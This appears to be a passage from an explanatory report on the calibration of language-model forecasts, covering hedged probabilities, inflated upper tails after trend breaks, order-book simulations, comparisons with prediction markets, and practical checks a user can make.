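The last step corrects hedging. Alur and colleagues say that models give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right, and suspect that training on human ratings is the cause. Their remedy, Platt scaling, is the same two-number correction of the log odds that Huang and Wang applied to shoppers' buying probabilities. Doubling the log odds, for example, turns a forecast of 60% into 69% and one of 95% into 99.7%. When Metaculus applied a correction of this type to bots' yes/no forecasts from the first half of 2025, the bots' Brier scores improved by 0.016. That gain is small compared with the effect of search in the live test, although the two figures come from different questions.

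Models can hedge on probabilities and still give intervals that are too narrow, because the two errors arise from different questions. Correcting one could make the other worse. If a model expects a price of $100 with a standard deviation of $10, it should put the chance of a price above $110 at 16%. Making that probability more extreme amounts to assuming a smaller standard deviation, whereas widening a narrow interval requires a larger one. Anyone correcting a model's forecasts therefore has to fit the correction to the kind of answer they plan to use.

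### When growth stops

Models that score better on yes/no questions can still make errors that show up when they forecast whole distributions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked up to 29 models for five quantiles of future values, from 10% to 90%. They compared each model's average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) with its score on an index of general capability.

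The first test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled empires grow, fight and sometimes collapse. The models read a report on a game in progress and forecast quantities such as an empire's population and treasury. More capable models gave better distributions at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42). On yes/no questions about the same games, more capable models did better (0.45).

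The error was in the upper tail. More capable models detected fast growth in a quantity and raised their 90% quantile to match the trend, while their 10% quantile stayed about the same. When a war or a collapse ended the growth, the 90% quantile was far too high.

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. More capable models again did worse (−0.62), but they did better (0.61) when growth was linear before the same kind of fall. The reversal therefore needed both accelerating growth and a break in the trend.

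The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases, US house prices up to the end of 2005 and prices during hyperinflations. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose them knowing that the trend had broken. Suppose a fifth of all growing series go on to reach 1,000 and the rest fall back to 100. The correct 90% quantile is then 1,000. The usual penalty for this quantile is 0.9 per unit when a forecast is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high. Averaged over all the series, the penalty is 72 for the correct forecast and 162 for a forecast of 100. But on the series that fell back, the penalty is 90 for the correct forecast and zero for a forecast of 100. A forecaster who allows for continued growth will therefore score worse on a test that includes only crashes.

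Measles data avoid this problem because Merrill and colleagues used all 1,339 usable seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962, whether or not there was a severe outbreak. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). There was no such reversal for influenza, whose epidemics grow less explosively.

Some forecasts were so extreme that the choice of test data can't explain the error. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but followed the trend anyway. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high, so the centre of its distribution was wrong as well as the tail. When asked directly about the hyperinflations, models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases, so ignorance of history doesn't explain the error.

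Giving the models reminders or context did not reliably help either. Adding that the trend "may or may not continue" made no difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, though it helped somewhat for house prices. Naming the country and start date reversed the pattern for COVID-19, so more capable models did better, but it had no effect for hyperinflation.

Instruction tuning may be part of the cause. Merrill and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 on the artificial epidemics. Tuning made the CRPS at least ten times worse on 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Stronger models than any in the study have come out since, and most of the models tested answered with little or no reasoning. But more reasoning may not help, since the reversal in the strategy game was stronger among models that reasoned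 (−0.56).

Language models can do better than specialised tools on more ordinary series. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) pools ten runs of each method into a distribution. Three language models that read text about the series had a lower (better) CRPS than three forecasting models that used only the numbers. But CRPS can penalise overly narrow distributions too lightly, and pooling runs often produces such distributions. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the text helped than that the tails of the distributions were accurate.

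### Tests against markets

Market prices are a demanding standard because they combine the knowledge of many people with money at stake. Alur and colleagues tested their forecasting system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The system did slightly worse than the market price, but combining the two did better than the price alone, so the system must have contributed some information the traders lacked.

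A trader who bet on the system whenever it disagreed with the market price would be backing the less accurate forecast. The disagreement is useful only as a reason to adjust the market's forecast slightly, much as o4-mini's weak pay estimates made an average of five job listings more accurate.

In *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, Chen and Glasserman (2026) trained language models from scratch on sequences of events from a small simulated limit order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell at each price on an exchange. In the simulation, the next event depended only on the current list, and every permitted event was equally likely.

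The models learned the rules almost perfectly, and 95.5% to 99.4% of the sequences they generated were valid. But their forecasts depended on how the market had reached its current state, even though that history had no bearing on what came next. In 39% to 58% of tests, a model generated a continuation after one history but assigned it almost no probability after another history that led to the same list of offers. A table of how often each event had followed each state made this mistake in only 0.1% of tests.

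A trader who relied on such a model would pay trading costs to act on patterns that don't exist. These were small models trained on invented data, so the result doesn't measure how ChatGPT or Claude would do in a real market. But it shows that realistic output is poor evidence that a model's probabilities are accurate.

### Acting on a model's figure

There is much less evidence on what happens when people act on a model's figures than on how accurate the figures are. When 991 people made forecasts with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, their accuracy improved by 24% to 28%, which is encouraging for a model that is now old. But better forecasts on average don't guarantee better decisions, because the improvement could come from the centre of the distribution while the decision depends on the tail.

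The measured coverage of models' intervals gives a rough idea of how often people who rely on them could be caught short. Suppose a homeowner asks a model for a 90% interval for the cost of a repair and sets aside the amount at its upper end. They would expect to fall short one time in 20. In Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting test, GPT-5.4's intervals had 75% coverage. At that rate, the homeowner would fall short one time in eight if misses were split evenly between the two ends. Coverage was lower when the prompt stated no confidence level, and the homeowner would then fall short about one time in six.

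A correct estimate can also be the wrong figure for the purpose. Suppose the time a job takes is log-normal, with a median of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. A model that answers "10 hours" has the median exactly right, so there is no bias to correct. But the mean is 16.5 hours, so a manager who adds up the estimates for ten such jobs will budget 100 hours for work that takes 165 on average.

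An error in a risk estimate matters most when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold at which the best action changes. If a blood test costs a patient $50 in money and trouble, and finding a disease early is worth $2,000 to her, the test is worthwhile when her risk is above 2.5%. If her true risk is 15% and a chatbot estimates it at 7%, the estimate is off by more than half, but she still takes the test and loses nothing. If the chatbot estimates it at 2%, she skips the test and loses $250 on average. A wrong decision does less harm when the true risk is near the threshold. If her true risk is 3%, she loses only $10 on average by skipping the test.

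Advice can also change the result it predicts. Alur and colleagues mention this as a general difficulty for forecasting, and it may have happened on Xianyu, where sellers saw the pricing system's suggestion before choosing a price. If sellers adopt a suggestion that is too low, it will look accurate when compared with their prices, and they will lose money without noticing.

### What a user can check

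No single check covers every kind of error, so it makes sense to check first for the kind that would do the most harm to the decision.

| Check | Warning sign | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's estimates with a few recent real cases | They miss by a similar factor in the same direction | Wrong centre, such as outdated prices |
| Ask for a 50% and a 90% interval in separate conversations | The 90% interval is much less than 2.4 times as wide, the ratio for a Gaussian | Missing tails, or a confidence level that the model ignores |
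| Ask for the chance of passing the limit that matters | The answer is well above 5% for a limit at the top of the 90% interval | An interval that is too narrow |
| Ask for a final total from two different amounts so far | The model adds a constant where it should multiply, or the reverse | Wrong shape |
| Ask about one case, then about the average of many | Both answers have the same width | Confusion between variation and uncertainty about a statistic |
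| For anything growing fast, look up how similar episodes ended | The upper end follows the trend well past any of them | An inflated upper tail |
| Ask for the source and date of each important fact | Every run relies on the same article | A shared error that pooling can't remove |

The second and third checks compare a model's answers only with each other. Inconsistency proves that something is wrong, but a model can also answer consistently from a mistaken distribution. Comparing its answers with real cases can reveal that mistake, and even a few cases can expose a large location error.

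Someone who asks for many similar estimates can also record them alongside the true values. If a model's 90% intervals are calibrated and its errors are independent, the true value will fall outside five or more of 20 intervals only 4% of the time. If the true coverage is 75%, as with the better models in the forecasting test, this will happen 59% of the time, so this check would fail to detect their overconfidence about two times in five. The record also provides the known answers needed to widen later intervals by conformal adjustment.
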